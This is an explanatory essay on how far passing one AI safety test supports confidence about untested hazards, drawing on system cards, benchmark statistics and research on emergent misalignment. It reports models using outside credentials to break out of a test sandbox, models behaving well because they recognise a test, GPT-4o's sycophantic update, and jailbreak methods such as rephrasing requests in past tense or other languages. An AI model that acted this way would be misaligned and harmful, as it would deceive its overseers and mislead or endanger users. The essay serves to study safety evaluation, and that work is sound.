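# Does passing one safety test show that an AI model is safe from hazards nobody tested?

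## What a safety test measures and what a pass is used to decide

A safety test, often called a safety evaluation, is a fixed procedure that measures how an artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves, or what it can do, with respect to one named hazard. A hazard is a kind of harm that a model could cause, such as helping with a weapon or flattering a user into a bad decision. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which are programs that answer instructions with text or computer code and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks on a computer. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that a developer adjusts during training. Nobody can yet predict everything a model will do by inspecting its weights, so developers give it sample tasks and score the results.

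Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, runs a long series of these tests before each release and publishes the results in what the industry calls a system card. The results help the company decide whether to release the model and with what protections. Some hazards always remain untested, either because no test covered the hazard itself or because no test covered a setting in which a known hazard could appear. People disagree about whether a good result on one hazard gives any reason for confidence about the untested ones, and much of the disagreement stems from how a test works and what people do with its result.

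### From a worry to a score

An explainer by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, divides the design of a test into three decisions: what to measure, how to measure it and what the result means. Suppose the concern is that a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. That is too broad to score, so the evaluator narrows it to an outcome, such as the model supplying technically sound laboratory protocols, and then to something countable, such as the share of biology questions the model answers correctly. Each step leaves out part of the original concern. The final score is a proxy for the danger because the test doesn't measure the danger directly.

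The finished test has a set of prompts or tasks, a scoring rule and a threshold, which is the score that separates a pass, or reassuring result, from a worrying one. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety, consists of multiple-choice questions about virology, some of which include images. Human experts averaged 0.221 on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, treats any score at or above that average as notable. Because the test measures a dangerous skill, a pass is a score below the threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, far above it.

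The same model, Mythos 5.1, did pass another biological test, which measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening at companies that synthesise genes. The lower of the test's two levels of concern required success against all ten target pathogens, and Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one. Yet Anthropic puts little weight on this test and intends to retire it. The automatic grader can reject approaches that might work and give credit to designs that would never yield a functioning virus. A pass can therefore be weak evidence even about the hazard the test is meant to measure.

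### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Both virology examples are capability tests, which measure what a model can do when it tries. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a good example. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program's actions away from other systems. It then gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by getting out. The score was the share of scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. That share was 39% for Mythos 5 and 21% for its successor Mythos 5.1, but 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

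Each of these percentages is a harm rate, the share of trials in which a model produces the harm under a specified method of prompting and scoring. Anthropic designed the scenarios to elicit the harm, so 3.1% does not estimate how often Mythos 5.2 would break out of a sandbox during ordinary work. That rate could be far lower, or it could be higher if the model behaved well in some trials because it recognised that it was being tested, which is called test awareness.

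Capability and propensity are hard to measure separately. A model that declines to answer a question about pathogens scores the same as a model that does not know the answer. To avoid this, Anthropic ran several of its biological capability tests on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which lacked the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. That version still occasionally refused.

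Results about ability and results about behaviour also reassure in different ways. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 showed a lower overall rate of undesirable behaviours than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and was much less able to perform cybersecurity tasks than the company's Opus models. If the finding about ability is right, it limits the damage Sonnet 5 can do in cyberattacks, whatever the user wants and however the model tends to behave. But it gives no reassurance about flattery, which takes very little ability. The finding about behaviour carries over only as far as real situations resemble the ones in the test.

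### Choosing a model and releasing one

People use a pass to make two kinds of decision, and different features of the result matter for each. One is selection, which means choosing among finished models by their test results, without changing the models. A firm that wants an AI system to work on its servers might compare the five Claude models above and choose the one with the lowest rate of sandbox-breaking. For this purpose, the order of the scores matters more than their level. The gap between 39% and 3.1% is a sound reason to prefer Mythos 5.2 to Mythos 5, but the gap between 3.3% and 3.1% is little reason to prefer either model. With 1,800 scenarios, the smaller gap amounts to three or four cases, and a second run could easily reverse it.

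Small changes to a test can also reverse how two models rank. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to suit newer models, Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic considers these shifts meaningless for its assessment of weapons risk, and it is probably right, because both models score far above the expert average on both versions. But someone using the test to pick the less dangerous model would have chosen Mythos 5 before the update and Opus 5 after it.

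The other decision is whether to release a model, which a developer makes by comparing it with a fixed threshold. A model can therefore fail despite being the best available, or pass while being worse than its rivals. Developers seldom withhold a model because it failed. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own framework for catastrophic risks, a model that crosses a threshold can still be released with sufficient protections. For known chemical and biological weapons, these include classifiers (programs that screen conversations live), limits on who may switch the classifiers off, and security against theft of the weights. Developers therefore often use a pass to decide the terms of release. A model that passes may still be restricted, however. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons but restricted its help with advanced biology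 anyway.

### One model, many verdicts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 presents its findings hazard by hazard. Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so there is no single answer to whether the model "passed on biology".

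Both verdicts required judgement as well as scores. Anthropic said it could not be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, and assumed as a precaution that it had. Its judgement on CB-2 relied partly on panels of specialists, who rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic then found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had counted against the earlier model.

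The other findings on Opus 5.5 are mixed. Anthropic judges that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It saw no sign that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities in cybersecurity. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled requests about biological weapons better than its predecessor, Opus 5, but handled requests about surveillance and influence operations worse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model has the best scores to date on the automated behavioral audit, a propensity test that covers thousands of simulated scenarios and that the company calls its most comprehensive test of alignment. But in a narrower test of Opus 5.5 as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Anthropic ran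 that test without the extra safeguards that customers get.

Outside testers also limit what they assess. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Opus 5.5 over ten business days before its release, using five tasks. It looked at one hazard, that the model might dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not attempt to assess the model's alignment or to verify that Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold.

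Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, covers a newer model and gives its verdicts in the same form as before. The model has not reached CB-2, and the risk from misalignment is low. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts both conclusions, the one on misalignment tentatively, but objects that nobody outside the company can tell what higher number would have triggered CB-2. The objection has force, because without that number outsiders can see that scores rose but can't check that they stayed below the threshold. The thresholds can also change, so a pass is relative to the rules in force at the time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its policy changes.

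A pass also belongs to a particular checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights at one moment. Anthropic, which calls these copies snapshots, saves and tests several during training. The specialists who rated Mythos 5.1 generally worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which the company considers representative of the final model. An earlier snapshot may not always be representative. According to thezvi, METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. That mismatch erred on the side of caution, because the testers saw the more capable model.

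### How far a result should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the exact amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds. If 80 models in 100 are safe, the odds of safety are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Before the test result is known, the odds that a model is safe come from the base rate, which is the share of models that are safe. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the model is safe than if it is unsafe.

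Suppose that 80 of 100 models are safe with respect to hazard A, and that 90% of the safe models and 30% of the unsafe ones pass a test for A. Then 72 safe models and 6 unsafe ones pass, so the probability that a passing model is safe from A is 72 out of 78, or about 92%. In terms of odds, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3 (90 divided by 30), which raises the odds of safety from 4:1 to 12:1. The result depends as much on the base rate as on the test. If only half of the models had been safe, the odds after a pass would have been 3:1, or 75%.

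Suppose there is also a hazard B, which nobody has a test for, and 80 of the models are safe from it. These are not necessarily the same 80 that are safe from A. Of the 78 models that passed the test for A, 64 are safe from B.

| | Safe models that pass the test for A | Unsafe models that pass it | Likelihood ratio | Safe before the test | Safe among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 3 | 80% | 92% |
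| Hazard B | 64 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 1.14 | 80% | 82% |

The pass raises confidence about A by twelve percentage points but confidence about B by only two. If the likelihood ratio for B were exactly 1, the pass would give no information about B, and if it were below 1, the pass would be a reason to worry about B. All these figures are invented. For real models, nobody has a list of a hundred models with known answers, so both the base rate and the likelihood ratio are estimates, sometimes little better than guesses.

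Such estimates can come from correlation, a number from -1 to +1 that expresses how closely two scores rise and fall together across models. At +1 the scores lie on a rising straight line, at -1 they lie on a falling one, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation. If passing and being safe each count as 1, and failing and being unsafe each count as 0, the correlation between passing and being safe in the imaginary example is 0.58 for hazard A and 0.10 for hazard B.

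People who disagree about how much a pass shows are in effect disagreeing about the number in the lower row of that table. Some think a pass is evidence only about the hazard tested, and that confidence about any other hazard has to come from testing for it. Others take a pass as partial evidence about other hazards, because they think whatever makes a model behave well in one respect often makes it behave well in others. A third group says it depends on how the model came to pass, and treats a pass as weaker evidence if the developer trained against the test by changing the model's weights to improve its result on that test.

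## The view that a pass covers only the hazard tested

The strictest of the three views is that passing a test for hazard A should not change confidence about hazard B. In the example of the hundred models, this means treating the likelihood ratio for hazard B as 1 until somebody has measured it. People can hold this view without believing that the ratio really is 1. Their argument requires only that nobody knows the ratio for most pairs of hazards, and that a developer who relies on a higher number should explain where it came from.

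### From test prompts to real use

A test draws its prompts from one population, and users draw theirs from another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that finding no harm in the first population sets no upper limit on the harm rate in the second. All the harm could come from a kind of prompt that is almost absent from the test and very common in use. For example, a model might answer every isolated question safely but give dangerous advice after an hour of conversation. It would pass a test made of isolated questions, whether 500 or 5 million, while putting everyone who talked to it for an hour at risk.

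A pass is informative about use only with what Kaur calls a linking assumption, some reason to think that the model behaves alike on test prompts and on prompts in real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055. This gap is only weak evidence against the tests, because they imitate attackers and the real queries came from ordinary use. The test prompts could differ from ordinary queries and still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to check this.

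A pass may also fail to carry over when only the wording of a request changes, because a model can learn to refuse certain phrasings without learning to avoid the harm behind them. Kaur cites published attacks that got past refusals by putting the request in the past tense, in another language, in code or as the words of a fictional character. These attacks give the strict view considerable support, because if changing the tense of a request can get past a refusal, there is little reason to expect the model to refuse requests involving a different hazard.

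Applied consistently, however, the argument about populations also undermines the claim that a pass covers the tested hazard. A pass on a test about biological weapons sets no limit on how often the model would help with a real weapon unless something links the test to real use. Anyone who takes a pass as evidence about the tested hazard already assumes such a link, so they can't reject a link to other hazards merely because it is an assumption.

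Defenders of the strict view can answer that some links are much easier to check than others. A developer can check the result for a tested hazard by rewording the prompts, collecting real ones and seeing whether it holds, but a hazard without a test has no second result to compare with the first. This is a good answer, but it supports only the more modest conclusion that the burden of proof is on whoever claims that a pass on A is evidence about B. Such a pass may still be evidence.

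### How much a pass shows about the tested hazard

The strict view gains further support from how little a clean result can establish even about its own hazard, on its own kind of prompt. A model with harm rate p gets through n independent prompts without a single harm with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives a simple bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

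Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it in a medical journal in 1983 for doctors who wanted to know what to conclude when a treatment had harmed none of their patients.

AdvBench has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harm on any of them, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean result. But a model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts has a 59.4% chance of passing all 520.

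Kaur's calculations show how quickly the required number of prompts grows as the harm becomes rarer. The last two columns compare a model with the stated harm rate to one with half that rate, and give the number of clean prompts needed to multiply the odds in favour of the safer model.

| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% | Prompts needed to double the odds | Prompts needed to raise the odds tenfold |
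|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

The eight public test collections that Kaur examined contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven have the 299 prompts required to test for a harm rate of 1 in 100, and none has the 2,995 required for 1 in 1,000. Even lower rates matter for a popular product. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. If each had held one conversation a week, a harm that occurred in 1 in 10,000 conversations would have occurred 50,000 times a week.

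These figures also overstate how much the tests show, because they treat every prompt as an independent trial. Test authors often write families of prompts by varying a template, and a model that handles one prompt in a family well will probably handle the others well too. If each family has 25 prompts and the answers within a family have a modest correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

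Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, so the arithmetic is easy to check. The inputs are less certain, because Kaur had to assume the harm rates, and few estimates for leading models have been published. A stricter grader that counts borderline answers as harmful would also find a higher rate in the same model, and so need fewer prompts to detect harm.

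The same arithmetic counts against the conclusion that safety tests are nearly useless. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1 in 100 or half that. Over 520 prompts, the worse model would produce about five harms on average, and the better one between two and three. A clean result is almost 14 times as probable from the better model, so it would turn even odds into a probability of about 93%. A result with exactly one harm also favours the better model, because the worse one would usually produce more, but it is weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 7. For frequent harms, then, a clean result changes the probability more than a single observed failure does.

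For rarer harms, a single harmful response is instead stronger evidence than a clean result. If one model causes harm at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 2,000, a clean result on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 in favour of the safer model, while a single harmful response has a ratio of about 1.5 in favour of the more dangerous one. On a test of this size, the two results are equally strong evidence when the more dangerous model's rate is about 1 in 750 and the safer model's is half that.

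A defender of the strict view can accept all of this, because it concerns only the tested hazard and prompts like those in the test. A clean run also helps least with the hazards that worry people most, if those are rare. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical limit and calculates that even a clean run of 100,000 would not double the odds of safety if the hazard's rate is below roughly 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any weapons hazard is that rare, since nobody has good measurements.

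More skilful testing can provide evidence that more prompts cannot. If a team of experts can draw the harm out of 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt provides about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. Kaur invented these percentages as an illustration, and the real ones are hard to obtain. To measure the success rate on dangerous models, a laboratory has to try the method on a model it already knows to be dangerous. Laboratories often build such models, but according to Kaur they almost never publish how well their methods work on them.

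### The same requests in other languages

An experiment with translated requests illustrates the argument about populations. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) gave 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights anyone can download. A translation program turned the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and a second language model labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Gaikwad then dropped the 25 requests about copyright, which measured ability more than safety because the model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones.

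That left 75 requests in each language. The model gave no unsafe answers in English. In the other five languages, it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts (9.3%), with five to eight in each language. By the rule of three, the English result puts an upper bound of about 4% on the model's harm rate for requests of this kind in English. The measured rate was above 4% in every other language, and the lowest was 6.7%, in Tagalog. The English bound may be correct, but it did not apply to the same requests in the other languages.

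Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof, and it can support little more than that. No speaker of the five languages checked the translations or the labels, and the labelling model may make more mistakes outside English. Gaikwad treats the figures as a lower bound, arguing that requests written by native speakers would probably expose more failures, but labelling errors could make the figures too high or too low. The statistical test gives a probability of 0.0013 that so large a difference would arise by chance, but it treats the 375 prompts as independent. They are 75 requests, each translated into five languages, so the true probability is likely higher.

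Naphade (2026) found a more mixed pattern in a larger comparison, *AIR-BENCH Live*, which scored 14 models from 0 (always complied with harmful requests) to 1 (always refused). Adding Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese prompts to the English ones lowered the average score for seven models, left it unchanged for four and raised it for three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell the most, from 0.65 to 0.53, while DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 0.49 to 0.52. These three languages are much better represented in training data than Yoruba or Swahili, which may explain part of the difference from Gaikwad's result. A pass in English carries over to other languages for some models but not others, and a buyer can't tell which from the English score.

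Two of the models that stayed the same, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had perfect scores in every language because their developers' moderation filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. These passes apply only to each model together with its filter, so a customer who obtained either model without the filter would have no test result for it.

Naphade's scores differ far more between hazards than between languages. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 0.98 on requests about weapons, 0.42 on requests for advice in heavily regulated fields and 0.21 on requests about automated decision-making. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.85 on weapons and 0.04 on automated decisions. Part of the gap may be deliberate, since a developer may want its model to refuse questions about weapons and answer questions about law or finance. But anyone who assumed that a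 model's weapons score applied to the other hazards would have been badly wrong. Even with differences this wide within each model, scores on different hazards could still be correlated across models.

Gaikwad argues that tests omit some hazards because test authors list the harms they know about, and most of the standard tests come from English-speaking teams in a few countries. An automated program can search such a list faster and more cheaply than a person can, but it cannot detect that a hazard is missing from the list. Gaikwad compares this with academic cryptography, where for about twenty years researchers judged a system by the mathematics behind it. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that almost all of it exploited faulty installation, careless procedure and human error rather than weaknesses in the mathematics.

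Reports of harm from real users can reveal some harms that tests miss. Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time in 2023 by translating requests into less common languages, and Gaikwad suggests that the much lower rate in the new experiment reflects what developers have learned since. The two experiments used different models and methods, so their rates are only loosely comparable. Gaikwad adds that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so they often miss the same harms that the tests do.

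### An update that looked good and flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT at the time. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please the user at the expense of honesty or the user's own interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks done before the release and why they failed to stop it.

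OpenAI had four kinds of check. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, along with chat performance and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A small number of ordinary users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their reactions with those to the old one.

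The automated tests generally gave good results, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI does not report the results of the safety tests for this update. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for some time and were researching related problems. Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable results and released the update.

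The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users. According to OpenAI, it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. On Sunday night the company changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

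On the strict view, the case shows that a developer can get good results on many checks and still release a model with a serious fault that none of them measured. One of the good results may even have been a sign of the fault. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI says that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. If people tend to like a model that agrees with them, a sycophantic model is more likely than an honest one to do well in a trial with users, and a pass in that trial would have a likelihood ratio below 1 as evidence about sycophancy.

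The case is weaker evidence about safety tests in particular, because the good results that OpenAI reports concerned skill, personality and popularity. It is also a single case, and it became well known because it went wrong. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and nobody has counted how often good results on the usual checks came with good behaviour everywhere else. OpenAI could also have been warned without a test for sycophancy, because expert testers noticed that something was wrong by talking to the model at length.

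### What one test's makers claim for it

Organisations that build safety tests often describe their own results in terms close to the strict view. MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and researchers, runs AILuminate, a large test that grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and weapons capable of mass harm. The paper that introduced the test, *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), says that readers should interpret the results strictly as measurements in specific hazard categories and uses, and that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety".

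MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says that the grades compare the safety of systems with one another, and that a grade "does not guarantee that a particular system is safe or reliable". It advises people not to rely on AILuminate alone. A system graded Good can still give unacceptable answers, because the grade means that it gave between half and one and a half times as many as a reference system, which MLCommons assembled from two of the safest small models that anyone can download. Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed standard, which requires that under 0.1% of answers be unacceptable.

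The official test has 1,000 prompts for each hazard in each language. If a system gave no unacceptable answers to those 1,000 prompts, the rule of three would still put the upper bound on its rate of unacceptable answers for that hazard at 0.3%, three times the limit for an Excellent grade. The overall grade rests on 12,000 prompts and is much more precise, but it averages over hazards that may differ widely.

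MLCommons says in its current description of AILuminate that the test covers only exchanges of one prompt and one answer, and leaves out hazards that take a longer conversation to appear, such as bias. Sycophancy is not among the test's 12 hazard categories either. GPT-4o has a grade of Good on the English results page of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. But MLCommons treats any change that affects a system's answers as creating a different system, so the grade would not have applied to GPT-4o's April update, even for the 12 hazards the test covers.

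On its results page for French models, MLCommons warns more bluntly that its tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a weakness while a good result shows only that the testers found no critical one. This wording seems to be left over from an early draft, since the same passage refers to version 0.5. It also goes too far, because 1,000 prompts with no harmful responses are evidence against a harm rate of 1% on prompts like those. The milder statement on the English page, that a good grade indicates a risk no higher than the reference system's "within the tested scope", is more accurate.

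These limits are common, though MLCommons is unusually open about them. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 well-known tests of language models and listed 57 ways a test could lead its users to a wrong or unsupported decision. The paper scored each test on five qualities, including how completely the test covered its subject, and all 26 carried significant risk on at least one. The scores depend on expert judgement, and five authors who separately assessed the same test agreed only moderately. Several authors had also helped to build AILuminate, one of the tests they scored.

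The strict view is hard to use as a rule for making decisions, because no developer can test for everything and people have to choose between models while some hazards remain untested. Naphade's list of risks grew from 314 to 335 when it took in laws and policies from 2024 to 2026, and the new entries included theft of a model's weights and cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself. A model that had passed a test for every risk on the old list would need 21 more. If a firm had two models that differed only in that one had passed a test for deception, the strict view would require the firm to treat them as equal on every other hazard until it ran more tests. If the unmeasured likelihood ratios are above 1, the firm would be ignoring information it already had.

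## The view that a pass on one hazard is evidence about others

On the opposing view, passing a test for one hazard usually raises confidence that a model is safe from others, because hazards share causes. A single feature of a model can make many kinds of harm more likely, so a test that detects the feature is evidence about all of them, including those nobody has listed. The two features with the best evidence are the ability to carry out long tasks and a general tendency to behave well or badly.

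### Hazards that need the same ability

To break into a company's network or sabotage a research project, a model has to take a long series of steps and recover when one fails. A model that loses track of its task after a few minutes can't do either. Developers call this reasoning an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) contrasts it with a control argument, that safeguards would stop a capable model from doing harm, and a trustworthiness argument, that a capable model would do no harm even if it had the chance.

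*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the inability argument for cyberattacks step by step. The developer first lists ways of misusing the model, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a person with no technical training uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer then chooses exercises that stand in for the attack and shows that the model does not raise the attacker's skill to that level. The developer concentrates on the easiest harmful scenarios, because if a model can't manage those, there is unlikely to be another area of high concern.

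That last step is an explicit inference from tested hazards to untested ones. It is reasonable as long as harder attacks require all the skills that easier ones do. Goemans and colleagues do not extend it to attacks unlike any known today, because it may be impossible to foresee them well enough to design a test. They would rely on monitoring after release for those attacks.

The example of the hundred imaginary models shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose that hazard B requires long tasks and that half of the 80 safe models are too weak to do them. All 20 dangerous models can do long tasks, but a test of this ability wrongly rates 2% of them as too weak. A low score then has a likelihood ratio of 25 (50% divided by 2%), which raises the odds that a model is safe from 4:1 to 100:1, a probability of about 99%. In the original example, passing the test for hazard A had a likelihood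 ratio of only 1.14 for safety from hazard B.

This reasoning depends heavily on the 2% error rate. A model can score low because the testers failed to bring out what it can do, so Clymer and colleagues want developers to show that it still fails after fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) aimed at the test tasks. The error rate also matters more as models improve, because when almost every new model can do long tasks, a low score is more likely to mean that something went wrong with the test. If only 4% of the safe models were too weak for long tasks, the same 2% error rate would reduce the ratio from 25 to 2.

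### A prediction that the argument would soon fail

In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted in the newsletter Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". The article, *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, described how quickly models were catching up with the tests. Lab-Bench, a test of practical biology, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

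The prediction has come true for some hazards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that by April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI still released it to the public, relying on refusals and on vetting the users who wanted its full abilities. In September the company announced that another model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's risk framework. According to Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026), OpenAI said Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, and it delayed parts of the release by several weeks to strengthen protections. Anthropic, as described earlier, treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help with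 known biological and chemical weapons.

For other hazards, developers still rely on a model's inability to cause harm, as Anthropic did when it judged that Opus 5.5 falls short of the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic also says that the model is still far from being able to replace the company's own researchers, and that its internal measures do not show AI doubling the pace of development for a sustained period. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that the abilities that bear on AI research are also getting harder to measure. Claims of inability are therefore becoming harder to support, because models are approaching the relevant threshold while tests are becoming less able to show whether they have crossed it.

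When a developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause harm, it loses evidence about many hazards at once, and the safeguards that replace that argument tend to work on one hazard at a time. Blocking requests for help with hacking does not prevent flattery or bad medical advice. Safeguards may also fail against the hazard they target. Britain's AI Security Institute found a general way past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version.

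### Bad code and bad advice

Once a model is capable of harm, broad reassurance that it is safe has to come from how it tends to behave. The best evidence that these tendencies carry over from one area to another is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in unrelated ways.

Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. A control model, trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, did not show the effect. This suggested that the model was responding more to what the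 flawed code implied about its writer than to the code itself.

However, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-4.1, showed significant misalignment after being trained on the control's educational examples, when the test prompts contained cues from that training.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that misalignment also spreads from training on bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the resulting models on 44 prompts, counting a response as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o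 broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

The rate of harmful answers varies widely with the model and the training. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Turner and colleagues in which a model of modest size gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. The broadest comparison, by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, covers eight models and 13 sets of training data, or 104 combinations. It measures eight behaviours, among them deception, sycophancy, discrimination and help with weapons, and leaves out test prompts on the subject of the training. For each behaviour, the size of the change is

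shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change and a shift of 1 means every scored answer became bad. The average shift was 0.233 for models trained on bad examples and −0.023 for controls trained on good ones, nearly all of which used the same prompts. Ministral 3 14B had the largest average shift, 0.565, but it also lost some general ability, which may account for part of the shift. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, perhaps because the training method left much of the model's internals unchanged.

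The behaviours moved closely together, which is the most useful result for the argument from shared causes. A single dimension, roughly how far a model had shifted overall, accounts for 77.5% of the variation across the eight behaviours. If the behaviours had varied independently, the figure would have been closer to an eighth. But with only eight models, much of this pattern could come from just two, one that shifted a great deal on most behaviours and one that hardly shifted at all.

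Deception and help with weapons fitted the pattern least well. The automated judges also agreed least with a human annotator on these two behaviours, so some of the misfit may be measurement error. If the misfit is real, tests of other behaviours are weaker evidence about whether a model will help with weapons.

### Characters inside the model

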